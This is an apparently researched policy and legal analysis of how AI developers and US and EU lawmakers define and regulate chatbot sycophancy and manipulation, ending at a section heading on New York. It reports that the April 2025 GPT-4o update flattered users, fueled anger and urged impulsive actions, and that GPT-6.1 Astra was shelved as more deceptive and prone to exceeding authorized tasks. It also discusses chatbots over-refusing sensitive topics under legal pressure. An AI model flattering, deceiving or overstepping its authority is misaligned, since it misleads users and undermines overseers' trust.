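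Anthropic does not define sycophancy, but it tells Claude not to flatter people or try to maximize engagement or reliance. It compares good engagement to the appeal of a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

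Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust much of its behavior, but under Anthropic's constitution they may not turn it against their users. They may not, for example, order it to manipulate users by creating false urgency, exploiting emotions or making threats. Neither manipulation nor sycophancy is among the "hard constraints", the few things Claude must never do under any instructions, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties.

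To measure sycophancy, Anthropic had to be more specific. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes Anthropic's description of an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. These figures depend on a working definition that is narrower than the constitution's idea of a good friend, and Anthropic could change that definition without amending the constitution.

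### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company reviews a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

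This threshold determines when the company must act and gives the model no guidance on how to respond. The framework contains no sample conversations and leaves evaluators to decide how much change is "substantial" and how much harm is "severe". A chatbot that overpraised millions of drafts would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

| | What it defines | What it shows by example | What it leaves to judgment |
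|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Which instructions take priority | Compliant and violating replies, such as those about the lava cake | When agreement or praise goes too far |
| Anthropic's constitution | Manipulation | Legitimate and illegitimate ways to influence people | What counts as sycophancy, and which emotional appeals are relevant |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A level of dangerous capability | No conversations | How much change and harm the level requires |

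OpenAI once had a similar threshold. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its most capable models, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous behavior. The company had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. It dropped persuasion when it revised the framework on April 15, 2025. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

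The argument for this is reasonable, since persuasion rarely does sudden, irreversible damage and companies often can't detect an influence operation until people are using the model. But two of the three substitutes deal with customers who misuse the product. Only the Model Spec covers a model that tries to influence its own users, and OpenAI did not yet have a dependable way to enforce it.

OpenAI does not appear to have restored persuasion to the tracked list, although Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, partly fills the gap because it requires the company to assess harmful manipulation even if its own framework does not track it.

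### How a company enforces a principle

A company enforces its principles mainly by training the model, testing it, and deciding whether to release it. The company may also publish the results, which lets others check its work.

Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training material. Claude generates conversations in which the constitution is relevant, along with suitable replies, and ranks possible answers by how well they fit it. OpenAI described its method in a May 2025 account of the GPT-4o episode. It first trains a model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then it has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals and their weights therefore determine what the model learns, whatever the written principles require. Research is mixed on whether good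 behavior learned this way carries over to unfamiliar situations.

Testing checks whether a trained model follows the written rules. OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that it had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models followed each principle. Outsiders can attempt this too because the principles are public. In *SpecEval* (2025), researchers tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about behavior, using developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

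Somebody then has to decide whether to release the model. Georgetown Law's questions for companies include who approves an update and whether the pay of the executives responsible for sycophancy depends on user growth. A company's principles have little effect on this decision if the person who approves the release sees only popularity figures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ten days after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that broke the company's rule against sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation thin, but its second was longer and unusually detailed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Willison compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

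OpenAI released the update on April 25. It combined several changes that had individually looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the new model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

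OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described user ratings as part of how the company taught its models to apply the Spec's principles. If people prefer agreeable answers, training on their ratings undermines the principle against sycophancy that it is supposed to teach.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality, and the results looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It also gave the update to a small group of users in an A/B test, and the thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns suggested that they liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process.

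OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over those impressions and released the update. Roth's *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* highlighted this decision, which OpenAI itself called wrong. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

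OpenAI then promised several new checks:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would treat problems of behavior, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.
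- It would test more thoroughly whether models followed the Spec, and announce even subtle updates.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the main chat version was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, with a score of 0.052 compared with 0.145. It had also used such scores as a reward in training. OpenAI was still working on the problem on October 29, 2026, the day the new Spec came out, when it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce "overly flattering language", according to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The update applied to users on the free and cheapest plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. The notes include no measurements of flattery before or after the update.

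### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On September 28, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

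This is good evidence that a company will give up a release because of its own standards, without a regulator's order. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so over flattery. In 2025 the numbers supported release and only the testers' impressions counted against it, while in 2026 the tests themselves found the problem. The commercial pressures also differ, because customers who let a model operate their software have good reason to object if it exceeds its authority, but many users like being flattered. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would now hold back a popular model because a few testers thought it was too eager to please.

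### When the company can change the rule

A company can rewrite or waive its own rule whenever the rule becomes inconvenient. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks by publishing a revised Preparedness Framework. The revised framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and would acknowledge it publicly. In October 2026, OpenAI moved the principle on limiting the side effects of a model's actions from the root level, where nobody could override it, to the user level.

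Another advantage of a company's own rules is that the company can revise them often, whereas a legislature could hardly amend a statute seven times in two and a half years. OpenAI keeps old editions and a list of changes online, so critics can compare them line by line. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where people disagree with the new balance. But this visibility doesn't stop a company from weakening a rule, and at most makes the change embarrassing.

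The law can give these documents more force. A company that publishes a promise and breaks it may have deceived consumers, and the FTC can act against deception without a specific law on chatbots. The agency built much of American privacy enforcement on this idea. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a website-hosting service, of misrepresenting how it used members' personal information. In 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating an earlier order, which had settled charges that the company broke its privacy promises.

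Behavioral principles are harder to enforce this way than privacy promises. OpenAI states in the Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, so the company could argue that no reasonable consumer would take the document as a guarantee. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to affect people's choices. A promise about procedure gives the agency a stronger case. If a company announced that it tested every model for sycophancy before release and then skipped the test, the agency could prove the statement false without defining sycophancy.

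A deception claim works only against companies that make promises, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to make fewer. A law can remove that option by requiring companies to publish a policy and follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has done this for catastrophic risks since January 1, 2026. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

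SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it does not cover ordinary flattery or manipulation. A legislature could apply the law's structure to sycophancy by requiring each operator to publish a policy, follow it and explain any changes. A company would then have to change its policy openly before departing from it.

Companies could still respond by publishing policies too vague to enforce. "Act with care", one of the Spec's five values, is a sensible instruction to a model, but an agency would struggle to prove that a company had violated it. The law could also require specific contents, such as a definition, a test, a limit on the rate of failures, and the name of the person who approves releases. Lawmakers would have few examples to copy. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert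 and colleagues, 2026) points out that little independent guidance exists on writing these documents and lists eight open problems.

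## The case for holding back: fair notice, free speech and overreach

Several business groups and free-speech advocates want lawmakers to wait, at least on behaviors like sycophancy that nobody has defined well enough to enforce a ban. These critics do not oppose every rule for chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) supports making chatbots refer suicidal children to crisis services but opposes laws against flattery.

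Ambrose mainly objects that users would judge the same reply differently. One user might find "please" and "thank you" polite and another might find them sycophantic. Ambrose also cites research in which people preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad, and argues that a ban would remove much of what draws people to chatbots. Ambrose would rather let parents restrict sycophantic language in their own children's settings and have Congress fund research before it acts.

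The preference is real, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study called flattering and critical models objective about equally often. Someone who mistakes flattery for an objective opinion has not really chosen to be flattered. Ambrose also cites Anthropic's 9 percent figure to show that most replies are not sycophantic, but it covers only conversations about personal guidance. Anyone who relies on that figure also accepts that somebody can recognize sycophancy well enough to count it.

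The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from an association of New York employers, criticizes a draft of the state's chatbot law clause by clause. The draft treated personal opinions and emotional appeals as unsafe for minors, and the memo says this restriction would cover an AI tutor that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer". It says a ban on words like "I" and "me" would cover a shopping assistant that says "I found three options for you". The memo calls a clause on optimizing engagement circular because it gives companies no way to tell optimization from a helpful answer. The Business Council asked legislators to wait and see how New York's existing law on AI companions worked, since it had been in effect for less than six months.

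### Two tests for vagueness

These complaints correspond to a rule of US constitutional law. The guarantee of due process allows a court to block a law that is too vague. Under the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a law is too vague if it either fails to give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to understand what it prohibits or authorizes or encourages arbitrary enforcement.

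*Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971) shows both problems. The city had made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way that was "annoying" to passersby. People differ in what annoys them, so nobody on the sidewalk could know in advance whether they were breaking the law, and a police officer could arrest anyone he disliked. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down. Ambrose's point about "please" and "thank you" is similar, because a ban on sycophancy could make a company's liability depend on how a particular user or official reacts.

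Courts tolerate more vagueness in some laws than in others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that economic regulation faces a milder vagueness test, partly because businesses can check the law before they act and can often ask the regulator what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil rather than criminal. They are stricter when a law restricts speech, because people unsure what is banned will avoid lawful speech too. A flattery clause is therefore much more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if a court treats a chatbot's reply as a product feature rather than as speech.

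### NetChoice v. Bonta

The closest test so far concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law meant to protect children's privacy, safety and well-being online. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the law took effect. In the latest appellate ruling, on March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court kept five of the law's provisions on hold because NetChoice was likely to prove them vague.

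Four of the provisions limit what businesses may do with children's personal information. The fifth bars businesses from using dark patterns to lead children to give up unnecessary data or forgo privacy protections. Businesses also may not use them to steer a child into other conduct if they know, or have reason to know, that it would be "materially detrimental" to that child.

| Wording | Where it appears | Did the court find it vague? |
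|---|---|---|
| "materially detrimental" to a child's "physical health, mental health, or well-being" | One data provision and the ban on dark patterns | Yes |
| "best interests of children" | Exceptions to the other three data provisions | Yes |
| "knows, or has reason to know" | One data provision and the ban on dark patterns | No, but it did not cure the vagueness |
| "dark pattern" | The ban on dark patterns | No, but defining it did not cure the vagueness |

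California argued that "materially detrimental" plainly means meaningful harm, and gave examples such as using a child's data to connect the child with a sexual abuser or to recommend tobacco. The Ninth Circuit considered these examples extreme and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the law gave no guidance. The judges were also troubled that the law used the singular "child", because a company with millions of young users could face liability whenever one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material. Penalties were up to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

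The "best interests" standard comes from family law, where a judge applies it to one child after hearing evidence about that child's life. The Design Code would have required a company to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service.

California also argued that a business would be liable only for harm it had reason to know about. The court compared this with drug cases, in which a defendant may have reason to believe that someone will use a chemical to make illegal drugs. Whether the defendant has reason to believe this depends on the facts the defendant knows. But a company can know that its app keeps a child awake without knowing whether the law counts lost sleep as material harm.

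The judges accepted that California had defined "dark pattern", but the definition did not help a company decide which harms counted. The ruling did not depend on the broader dispute over what a dark pattern is. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California’s Kids Code Once Again* complains that people use the term for anything on a website that makes others do things they don't like.

This weakens the case for outcome-based rules, whose appeal was that they avoid defining sycophancy. A ban on chatbot praise that "causes that user significant harm" has both weaknesses the court identified, because it doesn't define the harm and a single user's reaction is enough for a violation. A legislature could reduce the problem by naming the harms, such as hospitalization or financial loss above a stated amount, or avoid both weaknesses by banning a specific act, such as confirming a false medicine dose.

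Supporters of the Design Code also point out that the ruling was narrow. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* notes that the judges objected to particular terms and did not find that these provisions restricted companies' speech. California could delete those terms and keep the ban on manipulation, and newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid the terms. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, treats the court's recent rulings as drafting advice. Johnson had filed a brief supporting the Design Code on behalf of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

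The ruling blocks only part of the law, but redrafting takes time. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) counts the blocked provisions among the law's most consequential. The other provisions may also remain unenforceable for a while, according to Holland & Knight (2026), because California agreed to a temporary pause the last time NetChoice renewed its challenge. The decision is also a precedent for federal courts in Washington and Oregon, which have their own chatbot laws, but not for federal courts in New York.

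### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

Critics' other constitutional argument is that conversation with software is still speech. In a complaint against Minnesota's warning labels for social media, NetChoice (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a therapist's challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. Under the quoted passage, no official may "command our tongues or silence our voices". Character.AI made a broader claim when a family sued it, arguing that the First Amendment barred every private injury claim in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The same article quotes a defender of users' right to receive chatbot output, who warns that without protection a government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders.

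If courts accept this argument, they may well strike down flattery clauses. US law treats a restriction as content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A ban on excessive praise seems to qualify, especially if it allows excessive criticism. The state would then have to prove that the ban is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and states usually lose under that standard.

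California lost that way in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when the Supreme Court struck down its ban on selling violent video games to children. The state's studies did not show that the games caused children to act aggressively. The evidence on sycophancy is stronger on causation, because experimenters randomly assigned people to flattering or critical chatbots. But they mostly measured attitudes after a short conversation, and a court might want evidence of lasting harm to children.

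No appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's reply is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat Character.AI's output as speech. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026.

Supporters of regulation can also cite a ruling on California's law against addictive feeds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge considered personalized feeds for minors a "mirror" of users' interests rather than free speech. A sycophantic chatbot also reflects its user's views, but it does so in newly written sentences, which look much more like speech than the order of posts in a feed does.

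Rules that require only a process can also raise First Amendment problems. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the Design Code's requirement that companies report on how their services might harm children, because it regulated the companies' own speech. The same court ruled that year, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A law that made operators publish a definition of sycophancy would be open to a similar challenge. The state could answer that a company discloses a fact when it describes how it tests its own product, but takes a position on a political controversy when it defines hate speech.

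A narrow list doesn't prevent litigation either. Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over Minnesota's ban on apps that make fake sexualized pictures of people, calling the ban "clumsy" and too broad. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes the company's challenge to a duty of "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies sometimes bring challenges they eventually lose, so these cases are evidence of cost and delay more than of invalidity.

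As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over the chatbot laws enacted this year. NetChoice sued New York in November, but over social media, challenging the state's warning labels (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*) and its SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

The chatbot laws may eventually be challenged in court. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Associated Press, 2026) reported New York's law on October 28, so opponents have had only a few weeks to prepare a case against it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) has argued that chatbot bills repeat social media laws that courts blocked on free-speech grounds. One of its lawyers helped represent NetChoice in the Design Code case.

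Anyone who sues before a law takes effect may find the vagueness argument easier to win than the speech argument, because a vagueness claim can succeed on the wording alone. To overturn a whole law on free-speech grounds, a challenger has to show how the law applies across the full range of services it covers, then compare the unconstitutional applications with the legitimate ones. NetChoice failed to do this for most of the Design Code.

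### Removing warmth or removing users

A company that faces large penalties under an unclear rule has good reason to avoid anything that might break it. Ambrose expects chatbots to refuse more often to discuss suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, including with teenagers who have nobody else to ask. If companies respond similarly to a clause on flattery, they might build a tutor that never praises a pupil.

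The simplest way to comply is to turn children away. The Business Council warned that New York's draft would push companies to do this, with penalties of $25,000 per violation and no chance to correct an innocent mistake first. It also objected that the draft made model developers liable for products that other companies built on their models. The Council expected developers to respond by restricting access in New York, which would most hurt students who use AI because they cannot afford a private tutor.

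Bloomberg Government reports that Meta and Character.AI have banned minors from their AI chatbots, but Ambrose describes Meta's policy as a ban on teenagers using AI characters without a parent's approval. Character.AI faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, a much greater threat than a dispute about praise. Its decision shows that a company will give up young users when the legal risk is high enough, but not that a flattery clause would create that much risk.

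Some lawmakers would see the loss of young users as a benefit, at least for companion apps. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have banned companion chatbots for everyone under 18, then signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026. The law requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). An operator that chooses the second option will also limit how its chatbot may flatter adults.

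The Design Code contained a similar choice, and the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on it in March, partly because a company could avoid estimating ages by giving everyone children's privacy protections. But that choice affected how companies handled adults' data. The free-speech objection is stronger if Adam's Law affects what a chatbot may say to adults.

### Existing law and other open terms

Critics also argue that states can already act against the worst conduct. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker on January 8, 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first state case over harm from a chatbot. The state relied on general privacy and consumer protection laws and alleged "unfair, false, misleading, or deceptive" practices, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. Pennsylvania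 sued in May over a Character.AI chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed mental-health professional, and neither state needed a definition of sycophancy to bring its case.

These laws probably do not cover a chatbot that tells a student an unfinished paper is nearly ready. A critic can reply that such flattery does too little harm to justify a law, which is reasonable if the harm doesn't build up. Recommending existing law while objecting to open terms is less consistent, because existing law uses the word "unfair", which is itself a very open term.

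Congress has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938, and courts have rejected claims that the phrase gives too little notice. The hotel company Wyndham made that argument after hackers broke into its computers three times and the FTC called its weak security unfair. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that Wyndham could have applied the statute's cost-benefit test to its own conduct. The FTC had also published security advice and earlier complaints against other companies.

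But three years later, in *LabMD v. FTC*, another appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonable" data-security program. The court found the order too indefinite to enforce because it did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. An agency might therefore win a case about unfair flattery and still have to specify what the company must change, which would require an operational definition of sycophancy.

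The comparison with "unfair" only partly supports flattery clauses. Congress wrote a test for unfairness into the statute in 1994, after decades of enforcement, whereas "sycophantic" has no comparable legal history. An agency could make up for some of that missing history with examples if it published them in advance. In *FCC v. Fox Television* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against broadcasters because regulators had tightened their policy on brief nudity and isolated swearing only after the programs aired. It did not strike down the indecency rule itself.

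A knowledge requirement can also help if it concerns a definite fact. A state could bar an operator from continuing to offer a model once the operator's own tests show that it confirms false medicine doses in more than 2 percent of trials. A ban on "knowingly excessive" flattery would help much less, since the operator would still have to guess what "excessive" meant.

Waiting also lets companies keep deciding what counts as sycophancy, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. Ambrose's proposal to fund more research would be more persuasive with a deadline, or with a standard for how good a definition must be before a legislature may use it. Without either, researchers could disagree about sycophancy indefinitely,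 as philosophers have about manipulation.

### Legal certainty in the EU

The replies about "unfair", knowledge requirements and official guidance address US constitutional doctrine, although similar arguments can matter elsewhere. The concern about leaving definitions to companies applies in any country.

The EU's principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to foresee their effects. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires that the law define criminal offenses before anyone commits them, and courts apply related principles to heavy administrative fines. But European courts accept that general terms become clearer as judges interpret them, and they expect businesses to take legal advice.

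In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of illegally selling medicines such as vitamin C and antiseptic alcohol argued that the definition of a "medicinal product" was too vague. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against him because a professional could have sought advice and recognized the risk of prosecution. The court is separate from the EU but influences EU courts.

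EU procedure also makes courts more likely to interpret an unclear term than to strike down the provision. A national court that is unsure what "purposefully manipulative" means in the AI Act can ask the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation then guides courts throughout the Union. The Charter also protects free expression, but judges weigh it against other rights and public interests, without the strong American presumption against content-based rules.

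The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation would therefore probably survive objections that might defeat a similar law in California. But the companies it binds won't necessarily have a clearer idea of what is prohibited, since a European court can uphold a term before anyone has explained how it applies to chatbots. The first company to face a fine may learn how the term applies only from its own case.

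## How California and New York wrote flattery into law in 2026

Two American states will soon have their own flattery clauses to interpret. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and California's on July 1. Both protect minors, and both began as drafts that used some form of the word "sycophancy". California's legislature later replaced the word with a narrower kind of conduct. New York's kept it but removed the condition that had limited it.

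### California's first definition

In February 2026, California legislators introduced two largely identical bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 in the Assembly and SB 1119 in the Senate. According to *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an April hearing, both bills built on a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed and then paused.

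The April text of AB 2023 defined sycophancy in two steps. A response was "sycophantic" if it validated a user's "preferences or desires" and the "primary purpose or effect" of doing so was to optimize engagement. It was "excessively sycophantic" if it was also likely to have a "substantial effect of subverting or impairing" the user's autonomy, decisionmaking or choice. The text prohibited chatbots from giving children excessively sycophantic responses, but not merely sycophantic ones.

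The second step came from the definition of a dark pattern in California's consumer privacy law, which was written for user interfaces. A chatbot's reply to a child's poem doesn't offer any particular choice, so it is hard to say which decision the reply impaired.

The first step also had a gap, because it mentioned preferences and desires but not beliefs. If a child wrongly believed that a classmate had stolen a phone and the chatbot agreed, a prosecutor would have had to argue that the child wanted to hear it. Flattery that did not increase engagement also fell outside the definition, however badly it misled the child. But because the definition included the words "or effect", a prosecutor could use a company's own A/B tests without proving that anyone had intended to keep children talking.

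The combined definition made this an outcome-based rule. A prosecutor would have had to prove validation, a link to engagement and a likely effect on the child's autonomy.

### The change in August

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills unless legislators amended them. In its April letter, *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), the coalition complained that many of the restrictions on what chatbots could write "lack clear standards". It cited the bans on trying to "diagnose or treat" a child and on discouraging breaks, and did not mention sycophancy. But the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, was already calling the sycophancy clause too vague to comply with.

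By summer the Chamber's coalition had taken up the same complaint. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, reports the coalition's view that "sycophantic" is a pejorative term with a subjective definition. The coalition wanted the bill to prohibit "specific, identifiable conduct." Committee staff suggested that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, consider clarifying the definition.

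Child-safety advocates also wanted changes. A teachers' union asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute offered to support the bill if it adopted parts of New York's bill, which had recently passed that state's legislature. Staff suggested that Padilla consider aligning the two bills.

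The June 25 text of SB 1119 still contained both definitions. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists only two later sets of amendments, on August 17 and August 28, so the Assembly must have replaced the wording on one of those dates. AB 2023 did not advance after the Senate moved it to the inactive file on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). SB 1119 passed on August 31 as Adam's Law, named after a California teenager who died by suicide.

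The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists 14 things that an operator must take "reasonable measures to prevent" its chatbot from doing with a child. The thirteenth is "Using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context." The law doesn't define praise, flattery or context.

The bill's authors do not appear to have explained this change. In the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the press release on the bill's passage, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks says only that they "negotiated for months with stakeholders". The most likely explanation is that the new list gave both sides something they had asked for. It met the coalition's main objection because praise is easier to identify than validation that optimizes engagement. It also gained several items missing from the committee's summary of the June draft, and most of them address the advocates'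 concerns about simulated relationships. A chatbot may not express romantic interest in a child, claim to understand the child because of a special relationship, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support.

The drafters therefore seem to have broken one broad idea into several narrower ones, none of which is about agreement. This is odd, because the committee's main evidence was about agreement. Its analysis cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people did, and their experiments on quarrels. Both concern taking someone's side, which a chatbot can do without praising them.

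The duty also became weaker. According to the committee's summary, the June draft required "measures that prevent" each listed behavior, while the final law requires only reasonable measures. Governor Newsom's 2025 veto of AB 1064 may have influenced this change. That bill would have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviors, and Newsom worried that it could amount to a total ban. An absolute duty to prevent flattery would have raised a similar worry, since every chatbot is capable of flattery.

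The law keeps the autonomy test only for the interfaces of the safety features it requires. Operators may not use dark patterns in those interfaces, and the law still defines a dark pattern by its effect on autonomy. This rule doesn't cover a chatbot's replies, but a menu that steered parents into switching off a time limit could break it.

Summaries omit these details. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) shortened the June clause to "overly sycophantic responses", which leaves out engagement and autonomy. The authors' press release describes liability for "emotionally manipulative outputs" that promote isolation from friends and family, but the statute uses neither "manipulative" nor "isolation".

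### The duties around California's clause

Adam's Law lists forbidden outputs and also sets a process that operators must follow. Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, it must assess the risks to children, document the assessment, and take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it identifies. The operator chooses its own tests, but it must cite the public benchmarks (published tests that anyone can run) and the research it consulted. If it relied solely on public benchmarks, it must justify not conducting other evaluations.

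A company that ran only an easy public test would therefore have to write down why that was enough. But the law doesn't say what makes a justification adequate, and a company can avoid writing one by adding a small test of its own. The company also doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to the state.

The assessment covers harms rather than flattery. The law lists four:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
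- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

An operator has to study sycophancy only where it could cause one of these harms. The list of forbidden outputs doesn't include agreeing with the user, and this requirement partly makes up for that. Suppose an operator finds that its chatbot tends to confirm a lonely child's belief that everybody at school hates them. That could foreseeably cause severe emotional harm, so the operator would have to reduce the risk even if the chatbot never praised the child.

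Independent auditors, by contrast, must cover flattery, because they have to describe the controls and policies the operator adopted to comply with the whole list, along with any material deviation from the law. The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release, if later, and then every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A large operator's flattery controls could therefore be in use for 18 months before an outsider had to examine them. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can obtain the full report for cause.

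The stricter June draft required annual audits, gave researchers access to anonymized audit data, and directed the attorney general to write regulations for the audits. The Chamber's coalition had objected to much of this in April, and the final law contains none of it. The loss of the regulations probably matters most for flattery, because they could have specified how auditors should test for it. The final law leaves that to auditors and the companies that hire them.

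Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm from a violation can also sue, and parents can sue on their behalf. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

### New York's three versions

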